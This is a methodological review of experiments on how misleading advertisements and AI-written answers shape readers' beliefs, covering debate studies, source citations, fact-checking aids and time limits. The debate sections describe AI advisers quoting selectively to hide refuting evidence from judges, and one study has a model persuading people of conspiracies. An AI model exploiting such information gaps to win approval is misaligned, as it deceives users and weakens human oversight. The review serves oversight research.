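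Russo and colleagues tested ten magazine advertisements that they considered misleading. One, for Carlton cigarettes, listed the tar content of rival brands but left out several with the least tar. The lowest figure listed for a rival was 5 milligrams, although a brand with 1 milligram was on sale. For each advertisement, the researchers made a corrected version that changed only the misleading part. The corrected Carlton advertisement listed the rivals with the least tar.

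The researchers recruited 99 people from parent-teacher, church and women's organizations around Chicago, and dropped 17 who had trouble reading four or more of the advertisements. Each person saw a mix of original and corrected advertisements for seven or eight of the ten products, and answered questions about the other two or three without seeing an advertisement. The researchers asked about beliefs only after showing all the advertisements.

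Researchers studying advertising counted only mistakes that would help the seller. One advertisement listed a banana at 85 calories, when an average one has 101. Someone who believed the figure was below 100 counted as misled, but someone who guessed 150 did not, because the seller would have a reason to correct that mistake. This rule suits advertising better than a model's answers. A patient who underestimates a drug's benefit may refuse a useful treatment, and there may be no seller to correct them.

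The table shows the share of people who held the false belief for five of the six products whose advertisements Russo and colleagues found misleading.

| Product | False belief | Original | No advertisement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dole bananas | A banana has fewer than 100 calories | 92% | 44% | 20% |
| Chevrolet Nova | The car in the picture costs less than it does | 65% | 0% | 16% |
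| Carlton cigarettes | The lowest-tar rival has more than 1 mg | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Diet Imperial margarine | It can replace ordinary margarine in cooking | 100% | 85% | 24% |
| Granola bars | A bar supplies over 5% of daily key nutrients | 82% | 87% | 56% |

Only the banana and car advertisements produced significantly more false beliefs than seeing no advertisement did. Half of the people who saw the original banana advertisement answered exactly 85 calories, compared with one of the 36 who had not seen it, so they almost certainly got the number from the advertisement.

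For the cigarettes, margarine, granola bars and a breakfast drink, people held the false belief about as often without the advertisement as after reading it, but less often after reading the corrected version. Russo and colleagues call this exploitive misleadingness, meaning that the advertiser profits from a mistake people already make. The Carlton result doesn't establish this, because the corrected list gave people the right answer and would have reduced false beliefs whether or not the original had exploited them.

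The granola bars are a stricter test, because the researchers removed the word "wholesome" without adding any information. But the groups were small, and the published percentages correspond to 14 of 17 people and 9 of 16. Russo and colleagues mark the difference as significant, but an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

A corrected version can also be a poor comparison if it removes useful content along with the misleading part. To check for this, the researchers asked about one legitimate claim for each product. On average, 73% of people answered correctly after seeing either version, compared with 44% of those who saw no advertisement. The corrections therefore reduced false beliefs without making people less likely to learn the legitimate claims.

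The group that sees no text matters most when a false belief is already common. In *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*, Preston and Richards describe a case against the tyre company Firestone. Firestone presented a survey in which 85% of people had not taken the disputed claims from its advertising, but the court still upheld the finding of deception because misleading 10% or 15% of buyers would be enough. Russo and colleagues argue that no fixed percentage can show that an advertisement caused a belief. The granola advertisement, at 82%, would far exceed the court's threshold, although people who had never seen it were just as mistaken.

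Burke, DeSarbo and colleagues (1988), in *Deception by implication*, measured a kind of approval alongside beliefs. Using invented brands of painkiller, they compared literally true claims that implied too much with true information and with no information. Langton (1990), in *The Effect of Market Research Evidence in Deceptive Advertising Litigation*, reports that the participants were university students, who rated four of each product's qualities from "definitely false" to "definitely true" while the advertisement was on screen. They also rated how much they liked the brand and how likely they were to buy it.

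The exaggerated implications increased false beliefs and, to a lesser extent, liking for the product and intentions to buy it. Liking and intention to buy measure approval of the product rather than of the text.

### Choosing and wording the questions

An experimenter starts by listing the beliefs that a text might cause, including those it never states. For the drug text, the list might include the beliefs that the disease is common, that most people who take the drug benefit from it, and that it has no serious side effects. For each belief, the experimenter then needs a right answer and a question that does not reveal it.

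People may not mention a belief when asked an open question, but a list of options can suggest beliefs they didn't already have. Langton describes a study in which Mizerski showed 190 people a television commercial for a non-prescription medicine. The FTC suspected the commercial of implying a deceptive claim. Only 6% of people mentioned that claim when asked for the main points, and 16% did when asked which discomforts the medicine relieved, but 95% picked it when an interviewer read out a list. Up to 10% also picked bogus options, which were conditions that had nothing to do with the commercial, so a few people say yes to anything, but far too few to explain the 95%.

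The question itself may lead people to make an inference they did not make while reading. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, studied incomplete comparisons, such as calling a product "better" without saying what it is better than. People who paid close attention tended to fill the gap wrongly while reading. Those who paid less attention might fill it only when asked, and so appear to have been deceived by the advertisement.

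Asking about a false belief can also remove it. Russo and colleagues give the example of a lottery advertisement about the pleasures of spending a million dollars. People asked afterwards about their chances of winning will probably say they are small, but they might not have thought about the odds if nobody had asked.

Answers also depend on whether the question is about the text or the world. Langton reports an experiment in which Monaco and Kaiser played people a radio commercial for either Ford or Chevrolet, identical except for the name. Some people rated how true statements were "based on the commercial", and their existing preference between the two makes had no apparent effect. Others rated the same statements by their own opinions and beliefs, and answered as if they had never heard the commercial. Asking what a text claims can therefore make it appear to have a large effect on readers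 who have not changed their minds.

Langton also describes a study in which Rotfeld and Rotzoll showed 100 people advertisements with vague praise, then asked about factual claims that someone might infer from the praise. About 44% thought the advertisements had conveyed these claims, but only 11% believed them. For bogus statements unrelated to the advertisements, the figures were 28% and 18%. People believed the bogus statements more often than the implied claims, so the 11% is not evidence that the advertisements misled anyone.

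For the drug text, the experimenter should therefore ask how many people would avoid the disease, without adding "according to the text". If the experimenter wants readers to give probabilities, a payment rule that rewards honest answers can help. But asking only what readers believe may miss a change in how much those beliefs matter to them. In Mann and Gurol's study of advertisements for Listerine mouthwash, also described by Langton, the deceptive advertisement raised the importance people attached to false beliefs more than it strengthened those beliefs.

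Experimenters must also decide whether readers can look back at the text while answering. Gaeth and Heath (1987), in *The Cognitive Processing of Misleading Advertising in Young and Old Adults*, found that younger adults were less easily misled than older adults when they had the advertisements in front of them, but found no difference when both groups answered from memory. Testing from memory measures what people take away from a text, but it can hide differences in how well they can examine it.

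### Switching sides and shifting conviction

Recent experiments with AI often measure beliefs before and after reading. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to each judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. People rated each statement on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100%, read an AI-written response, and then rated the statement again. They could not choose 50%, so they had to take a side.

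Wu and colleagues record a belief switch when someone crosses the midpoint. They measure the amount of movement separately:

belief shift = a × (belief after − belief before)

Here *a* is 1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it, so a positive shift is always towards the AI's position.

Suppose a claim is false and the AI says so. A reader whose confidence in the claim falls from 90% to 55% has a belief shift of 35 points but no switch. A reader who goes from 52% to 48% has a shift of only 4 points but does switch. An experimenter who scores only true-or-false verdicts would record an improvement for the second reader and none for the first, although the first reader's belief moved much further towards the truth.

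The two measures also gave different results for the AI's tone. The average shift was 15.6 points when the response had a neutral tone, 13.2 when it was emphatic and 10.6 when it was hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Compared with the hedged tone, both other tones produced larger shifts, but only the neutral tone led to significantly more switches. People nevertheless said the neutral and emphatic responses had influenced them about equally (63 and 62 out of 100).

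Accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. But the AI was always right about the facts, so someone who agreed with every response would have scored 100%. The increase therefore does not show that people became better at recognizing the truth. Agreement with the AI on opinions, where the experiment had no right answers, rose almost as much, from 50.0% to 65.2%.

The comparison slightly understates the effect of the factual responses, since fewer people disagreed with those to begin with. The increase amounts to 46% of the initial disagreements on facts and 30% on opinions, so people were more willing to follow the AI on facts. But the experiment can't show whether they would have resisted a wrong answer, because Wu and colleagues didn't include any.

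One study checked whether people had understood the AI's response by asking them which side the AI was on. They got this wrong 9.8% of the time. They moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of cases, but away from what they thought its position was in only 12.2%. Without this check, an experimenter could easily mistake a misreading of the response for distrust of the AI.

### Asking before as well as after

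Asking people what they believe before they read, as well as after, lets an experiment use far fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison. If answers vary equally before and after, and the correlation between them is r, comparing two separate groups takes about 2 ÷ (1 − r) times as many people for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.7, that is nearly seven times as many.

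But the first question can change how people read. Someone who has just been asked how many people in 10,000 benefit from a drug may notice that the text leaves this out, while an ordinary reader would not. The first answer can also anchor the second. When Wu and colleagues asked again, they marked each person's earlier answer on the slider, which may have encouraged people to stay close to it.

People may also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the text. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) scored beliefs by their distance from a true or false label. Beliefs moved an average of 0.35 towards the right answer among people who received personalized replies from an AI, and 0.10 in a control group. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the AI with 0.35 instead of 0.25.

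*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) had no control group. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They didn't include a control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who talked to an AI about something else. That is reasonable when the main question is how the two kinds of argument compare, but the other study's control group shows that experimenters can't assume a control group won't change in a different task.

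The problem is worse when researchers report the size of changes without their direction. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), after people talked to a language model, their opinions moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of policy questions and 1.30 on another, on a 0-to-10 scale. Some of that movement may come from people answering slightly differently when asked twice, since changes in opposite directions do not cancel out in this average. The study also found that 72% of people enjoyed the conversation. It therefore measured approval and belief change in the same people, but not accuracy, because the questions had no right answers.

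An experimenter can use a Solomon four-group design to measure the effect of asking readers what they believe beforehand. Only a random half of the readers are asked, and a random half of each group then gets the text. If the text has a smaller effect on people who answered beforehand, the first question probably put them on guard or anchored them to their earlier answers.

Readers who guess that a study is about misleading text may become unusually suspicious. To make this less likely, Russo and colleagues mixed in two or three other advertisements and asked about legitimate claims as well as misleading ones. Experiments on model-written text can do the same by including sound answers and asking about facts those answers get right.

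### Testing people later

Most of these experiments ask for beliefs within minutes of reading. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people for a month to see whether help from an AI taught them to recognize fake news. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, people judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated. They then discussed those items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, judged the items again, and judged new ones without help.

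People's accuracy on the items they discussed rose by an average of 21 percentage points. They judged the new items alone straight afterwards, and their accuracy on these was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The decline came almost entirely from fake items.

The study is only weak evidence that the chatbot damaged a skill. No group did the same tasks for a month without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline. Rani and colleagues also used different items in each of the three sessions, and those in week 4 may have been harder.

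Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that people partly recovered between sessions, since this decline was smaller than the one after using the chatbot. But the two declines differ by 8.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12, so the difference could be due to chance. The best-supported finding is that people did not measurably improve.

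These tests measured a skill on new items, not whether people remembered what they had learned about the old ones. Rani and colleagues note that an earlier study of AI conversations found a lasting reduction in belief in a conspiracy theory. A person could keep a corrected belief about one story without getting better at judging the next.

To find out whether a false belief lasts, an experimenter has to ask about the same topic again later, as Mann and Gurol did with a postal survey six weeks after their laboratory study. This is hard to do ethically when the text is deliberately misleading. In the conspiracy study, the researchers told people after the final belief question whether the AI had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Any later test would also have measured the effect of the correction. Delayed tests are easier to run with texts that people would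 have come across anyway, or on topics where a temporary mistake does no harm.

### Measuring approval and beliefs in the same readers

An experimenter can ask the same readers about both approval and beliefs, or use a separate group for each. Separate groups prevent one question from affecting the answer to the other, but they give only group averages. In the drug example, 92% of readers rated the short text as accurate and 85% overestimated the benefit. If these figures came from separate groups, the share of readers who did both could be from 77% to 85%. That range is narrow only because both figures are high. With 60% and 50%, it would be 10% to 50%, and the experimenter could not tell whether the readers who approved were the ones who were misled.

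Asking the same readers both questions settles this, but the order matters. Readers who have just rated the drug text as accurate may rely on it more when estimating the benefit, while those who estimate the benefit first may notice the missing numbers and rate the text lower. Russo and colleagues similarly expected that thinking about the odds of the lottery would make people less keen to buy a ticket. Marcoccia and colleagues found that even asking about confidence made people less likely to say "I don't know" to other questions.

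A good compromise is to ask everyone both questions in random order. Each person's first answer is unaffected by the other question, so the experimenter can use the first answers to calculate average approval and average accuracy as if the two halves were separate groups. The full set of answers shows how many people both approve of the text and hold a false belief. If people who rate the text first overestimate the drug's benefit more often than those who rate it second, the rating has affected their beliefs, and the experimenter should use only the first answers for the averages.

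## What readers are allowed to check

An experimenter has to decide whether readers may check a text against the evidence behind it. For example, people who read only that a drug "halved the risk" could correct their impression by looking at the trial's results. When the writer can see evidence that readers cannot, the design has an information asymmetry.

Experimenters have given readers four levels of access to evidence:

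- Readers with no access have only the text and what they already know, like the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment.
- Readers with quoted extracts see parts of the source, but someone else has chosen the parts.
- Readers with full access under time pressure can look anywhere in the source but cannot read all of it, like those in Wen and colleagues' reading task.
- Readers with open search can look for their own evidence, as Yazan and colleagues' participants could.

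### Why experimenters hide evidence

Hiding the source from readers imitates situations where a model has information its user lacks. Someone who asks a chatbot about case law has usually not read the cases, and may not be able to. Real examples are hard to study because few people can supply a reliable answer key. With a short story, the experimenter can create the same gap by showing the story to the writer but not the reader, and can get the answer key from people who have read it.

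But hiding the source also makes some errors impossible for readers to find. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and nothing that readers can see distinguishes 20 of the 40 wrong answers from the right ones. The best possible reader rejects the other 20 wrong answers and accepts the remaining 80 answers. The false positive rate is then 50%, and approval exceeds output correctness by 20 points, even though the reader was neither careless nor swayed by style. A more suspicious reader who also rejected a quarter of the 80 answers that look alike would catch 5 more wrong answers but reject 15 right ones, reducing accuracy from 80% to 70%.

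Readers' prior knowledge can partly replace the missing evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which language models argued for true or false claims. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people with little confidence in their own answer, but false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. Only 21% of people's initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

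Michael and colleagues chose science fiction stories so that judges could not answer from general knowledge. In 91% of their debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

### One adviser or two

Michael and colleagues tested debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two advisers argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each adviser has a reason to expose the other's errors, so debate should help if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Several teams tested this on hard questions from the QuALITY reading test, each with one right and one wrong answer.

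In the earliest of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the whole passage. In one condition, workers also saw short extracts that hired writers had picked to support each answer. In another, they saw the extracts and a written argument for each answer. The extracts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further. Workers who reported reading the extracts were more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Nearly a quarter of those surveyed had ignored the arguments because they distrusted them.

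The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, which might have explained the result. The team therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They picked the 16 most accurate of 32 judges and gave them five minutes per judgement, again with access to the passage. The arguments still did not help the judges answer the questions.

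Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the full story. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both advisers and judges. In each round of a debate, each adviser could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted exactly from the story. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who had twice the space and was assigned the wrong answer half the time. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. By the time they stopped a debate, the debaters had revealed an average of 3.5% of the story.

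*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human advisers with GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one judges saw three rounds of argument, limited to 900 words in total, and a tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly. In a separate test on other questions, judges saw only the question and the two answers.

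| Experiment | What judges could check | No arguments | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Whole passage for 90 seconds, plus extracts | 72–74% | not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Whole passage for 5 minutes, plus extracts | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | Quotations only | not tested | 74% | 84% |
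| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advisers | Quotations only | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The ranges in the top row cover questions whose wrong answers the researchers selected in different ways. Those workers scored 63–70% with the passage alone. In the two-round experiment, judges could also decline to answer, and did so about 7% of the time.

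Khan and colleagues' judges did almost as well after a debate as people who read the whole story. Pang and colleagues' annotators scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions with no time limit, though they would probably have done better on the less ambiguous ones Khan and colleagues selected. The judges did much better than the workers who had the entire passage for 90 seconds. The judges and workers differed in skill and answered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a few well-chosen quotations can help readers more than a full source they have no time to read.

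### What the second adviser adds

The mistakes judges made with a single adviser show why hiding the story from them matters. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every wrong verdict. In 74% of the single-adviser mistakes, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. These advisers quoted real lines that seemed to support their case and avoided the lines that would have refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none could not tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed, whereas an opponent who has read the story can quote any that exists.

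Michael and colleagues classified 52% of the mistakes with human advisers in the same way. When these advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. If half the advisers argued for the right answer and half for the wrong one, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of the right answers. Judges therefore accepted about 64% of all answers when only 50% were right, a gap of 14 points.

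GPT-4 produced a gap in the opposite direction. Judges accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, but also just 74% of its right ones. On the same assumption, they accepted about 44% of answers, 6 points below the share that were right. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who caught GPT-4 making a clumsy false claim knew it was arguing for the wrong answer, but never got such a clear signal when it was arguing for the right one. Hiding the story makes a large gap possible, but the gap's size and direction also depend on how well the adviser can exploit what the judge doesn't know.

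Khan and colleagues tested this more directly, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. As they made a single adviser more persuasive, the judge accepted its answers more often and became less accurate, as Wen and colleagues found in people. When they made two opposed advisers more persuasive, the judge became more accurate. The evidence from human judges is more limited. They were less accurate after debates between weaker models, but those debates covered different questions.

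Debate depends on judges being able to trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, an adviser could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not detect the invention. Their model judges did worse when the quotations were removed from the arguments, and best when they saw only the quotations. A small replication by Fleming found that debate also helped when nobody had optimized the models for persuasion.

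Later work suggests that debate helps mainly when judges lack the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) review this research, including a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, and conclude that judges gain little from debate once they have the same information as the advisers. The experiments on people fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because none randomly assigned which judges could see the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges also saw fewer rounds and could not question the advisers, although questioning did not affect accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates.

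### Sources and explanations

A chatbot user can often check an answer by following a link. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of links by measuring both approval and accuracy in the same 308 people. The study used 12 factual questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

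Each participant answered eight questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta, which was right on four of them. Its responses came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to three real web pages. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search for anything else. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer.

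| What the response included | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reader accuracy | Rating of justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 2.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 5.5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 4.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 5.7 |

The last two columns average the results for right and wrong answers. Accuracy is low because the questions were hard and the wrong answers were often more plausible than the right ones.

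Explanations led people to accept more answers, right or wrong, while sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Yet people rated an explanation alone as a much better justification for an answer than sources alone. A developer who chose between the two by these ratings would pick the one that left readers less accurate. Choosing by acceptance would lead to the same mistake, since acceptance exceeded Theta's 50% correctness by 20.8 points with sources alone and by 30.5 points with an explanation alone.

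Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. People chose whether to open sources, so some of that difference may be because more careful people opened them. Those who opened a source also rated Theta's wrong answers lower (4.1, compared with 4.9 among those who did not).

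People may also check more when someone is watching. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the main experiment.

Readers can find some errors without any outside evidence. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so Brazil's share is roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions apparently helped people reject wrong answers, but with only three such explanations, the difference might partly come from the questions.

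### Evidence with and without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, let raters search the web while they judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The full set had 1,918 sentences, and three trained fact-checkers assessed each one to produce the answer key.

The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for unassisted raters, but on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was least confident about. People were more accurate than that, so the researchers looked for the best way to assist human judgement on those sentences.

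They compared ten conditions, with a different group of about 72 raters in each. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives results for four of the groups on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
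| Search results only | 68.7% | about the same as unassisted | about the same as unassisted |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Jain and colleagues don't state the 45%, but it follows from their other figures. Raters who saw everything did very well when the AI was right, but lost most of that gain by following it when it was wrong. Another group, who could earn a bonus for accuracy, also over-relied on it. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Only this form of assistance significantly improved overall accuracy.

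When the verdict was wrong, raters did clearly worse than unassisted raters if it appeared with reasoning or a confidence score. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that explanations made wrong answers more acceptable. Raters who saw only the wrong verdict did not do significantly worse than unassisted raters, although the result was close to the usual threshold.

Another group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. They scored 64.9%, slightly below the unassisted group, though the difference was not significant. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit when it was right either. The result fits the idea that debate adds little when people can look for evidence themselves, but the test was weak because the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Raters also had to read twice as much text as in the next longest condition, so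 many may have skipped it.

In a later round, Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%, and search results with quotations no longer detectably improved it. The full output with a confidence score now lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The researchers attribute the change to practice, but they had no comparison group of new raters, and the people who returned may have been better at the task from the start.

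An experimenter who tested only new raters would conclude that quotations help, but one who tested only experienced raters would conclude that they do not.

### Which gaps remain when readers can check

Giving readers evidence should remove a gap if the evidence plainly contradicts the text and readers look at it. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment would probably have made few bad purchases if they could have read the product's specifications, which would show clearly whether a television has 8K resolution. In the QuALITY experiments, most of the mistakes with a single adviser also happened because the judge never saw some of the evidence.

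Wen and colleagues' readers had the story on screen but still accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the trained model than from the earlier version. The increase cannot be due to evidence being withheld, though three minutes may have been too short for readers to find what they needed. Being able to search freely does not guarantee that readers find useful evidence either, as the confusing search results in Yazan and colleagues' experiment showed.

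Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap each obstacle explains. People accepted 80.5% of wrong answers when they had no sources and 72.6% when they had sources they could choose to open. Those who opened at least one accepted 63%. If everyone had opened a source and done as well as the people who chose to, access to sources would have prevented about 8 points of acceptance and opening them another 10. The remaining 63 points would be wrong answers that people accepted even after opening a source, perhaps because the page did not settle the question or they did not read it closely.

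A gap measured among readers who cannot check may therefore be a fair guide to people who could check but don't, though it is a poor guide to people who do. It can be wrong even about people who don't check, because having the option can change how they judge a text. Adding links to Theta's bare answers raised their average rating from 2.7 to 4.2, although most people opened none. Conversely, Michael and colleagues' judges knew that a single adviser would be wrong half the time, which probably made them more suspicious than ordinary chatbot users.

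Experiments with hidden evidence are more directly informative about training, because a reward model that scores answers without seeing the source, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, cannot check them. Neither can a hired rater who receives only the answer.

An experimenter could measure how much of a gap comes from lack of access by randomly assigning similar readers to three groups. The first would see only the text, the second could also open the relevant evidence, and the third would have to read that evidence before answering. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of offering evidence, and the difference between the last two would show how much accuracy readers lose by not reading evidence they could have opened. Any gap in the third group would come from something other than missing or unread evidence. Giving each group texts from a model before and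 after training would also show whether the training misleads only readers who have not seen the evidence or also those who have just read it.

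## Time limits and payment for accuracy

If readers accept wrong answers to save effort, they should catch more of them when they have more time or stand to gain more from being right. The cleanest test varies only the time or the money and keeps the text the same. Vasconcelos and colleagues found this effect when they paid people more for solving mazes, but a path through a wall is easy to recognize as wrong. Experiments with chatbots and other AI advisers have had more mixed results, partly because several of them varied more than the time or the money.

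### A chatbot that is right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report three experiments in which 1,372 people answered a total of 9,593 questions. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

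People could consult or ignore a chatbot shown beside each question. For each question, hidden instructions chosen at random made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Because the errors were assigned at random, the difficulty of the questions cannot explain why people did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Difficulty could be part of the explanation if the errors were the model's own, since models tend to err on harder questions, which people are also more likely to get wrong alone.

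The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with the chatbot scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access therefore raised accuracy by 25 points in the first case and lowered it by 14 in the second, though Shaw and Nave report the drop as 15.

These averages include the nearly half of questions on which people never consulted the chatbot. If having it available made no difference to those answers, its mistakes lowered people's scores by about 27 points on the questions where they consulted it. They adopted 92.7% of the right answers it gave them and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

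Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. At the end of the session, those with it rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those without it. The chatbot was right about half the time, so its users averaged about 51% accuracy, only 5 points higher than people working alone. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 points with it.

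Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own without scrutinizing it. They think it goes further than the familiar tendency to save effort. Their first experiment cannot distinguish the two, because someone who expects a chatbot to be good at puzzles has little reason to check its answers. Their other experiments varied the time limits and the payment for accuracy.

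### A thirty-second limit

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for all but one of the seven questions. The researchers gave 228 of them 30 seconds per question and the rest unlimited time. The time limit did not measurably increase reliance on the chatbot. People consulted it on 49.9% of questions with the limit and 53.9% without, and they adopted 72.3% of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6% without. A time limit makes it harder to work out an answer, but it also leaves less time to type a question and read the chatbot's reply.

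Accuracy fell under the time limit whether or not the chatbot helped. On the question without a chatbot, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the limit. Shaw and Nave argue that a correct chatbot protected people from the effects of time pressure. People who had consulted the chatbot at least twice lost 8.7 points of accuracy under the limit when it was right, while those who had consulted it once or never lost 17.5 points across their questions.

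But people chose how often to consult the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. When the researchers combined all three experiments, they found no sign of a protective effect, since the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on questions without the chatbot and on questions where the chatbot was right.

Shaw and Nave also counted an unanswered question as wrong, which is common in research on time pressure but combines people who accepted an error with people who ran out of time. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer. With unlimited time, 70 accept it and 30 reject it. With a limit, 60 accept it, 20 reject it and 20 run out of time. Accuracy falls from 30% to 20%, even though fewer people accept the error. An experimenter who wants to know whether time pressure makes readers easier to mislead should report unanswered questions separately.

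### Ten minutes or thirty

The amount of time people have can also determine whether AI appears to help. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. In the scenario, a company had polluted the water and offered to deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, some of them unreliable, and wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

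The researchers gave people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. They also varied when people could use a chatbot that had all the documents: in the first third of the session, throughout, in the last third, or never. Essays gained a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgement of a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each invented fact, repeated argument or writing error.

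| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Main ideas recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when the limit was 10 minutes, but when it was 30 minutes, the best essays came from people who had started alone. If an experimenter had tested only one session length, the choice of length would have determined whether they recommended early access to AI.

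There is strong evidence that time changes the effect of AI (p < 0.001 for the overall pattern), but weaker evidence that AI made essays worse in the long session, because no two groups' essay scores differed significantly at 30 minutes. Recall did differ significantly between people who always had the chatbot and people who never did.

More time apparently helps only if people use it to think. All participants stayed until the time ran out, but those who had the chatbot from the start gained only 0.7 or 1.2 points from the extra 20 minutes, while those who started without it gained 3.0 or 3.9. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so they would not have revealed this difference.

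The study is better evidence about how to choose a time limit than about the size of the gap between approval and accuracy, because it did not test whether people accept wrong answers. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their own trials where the chatbot misrepresented a document, and the essay score measures the quality of an argument.

### Limiting time and recording it

The same time limit can be stricter for some texts than for others. At four words a second, a reader needs about 10 seconds to read a 42-word answer and 38 seconds to read a 150-word one. With a 30-second limit, this reader could check the short answer but not finish the long one. If the long answer misled more people, the experimenter could not tell whether its content or its length was responsible.

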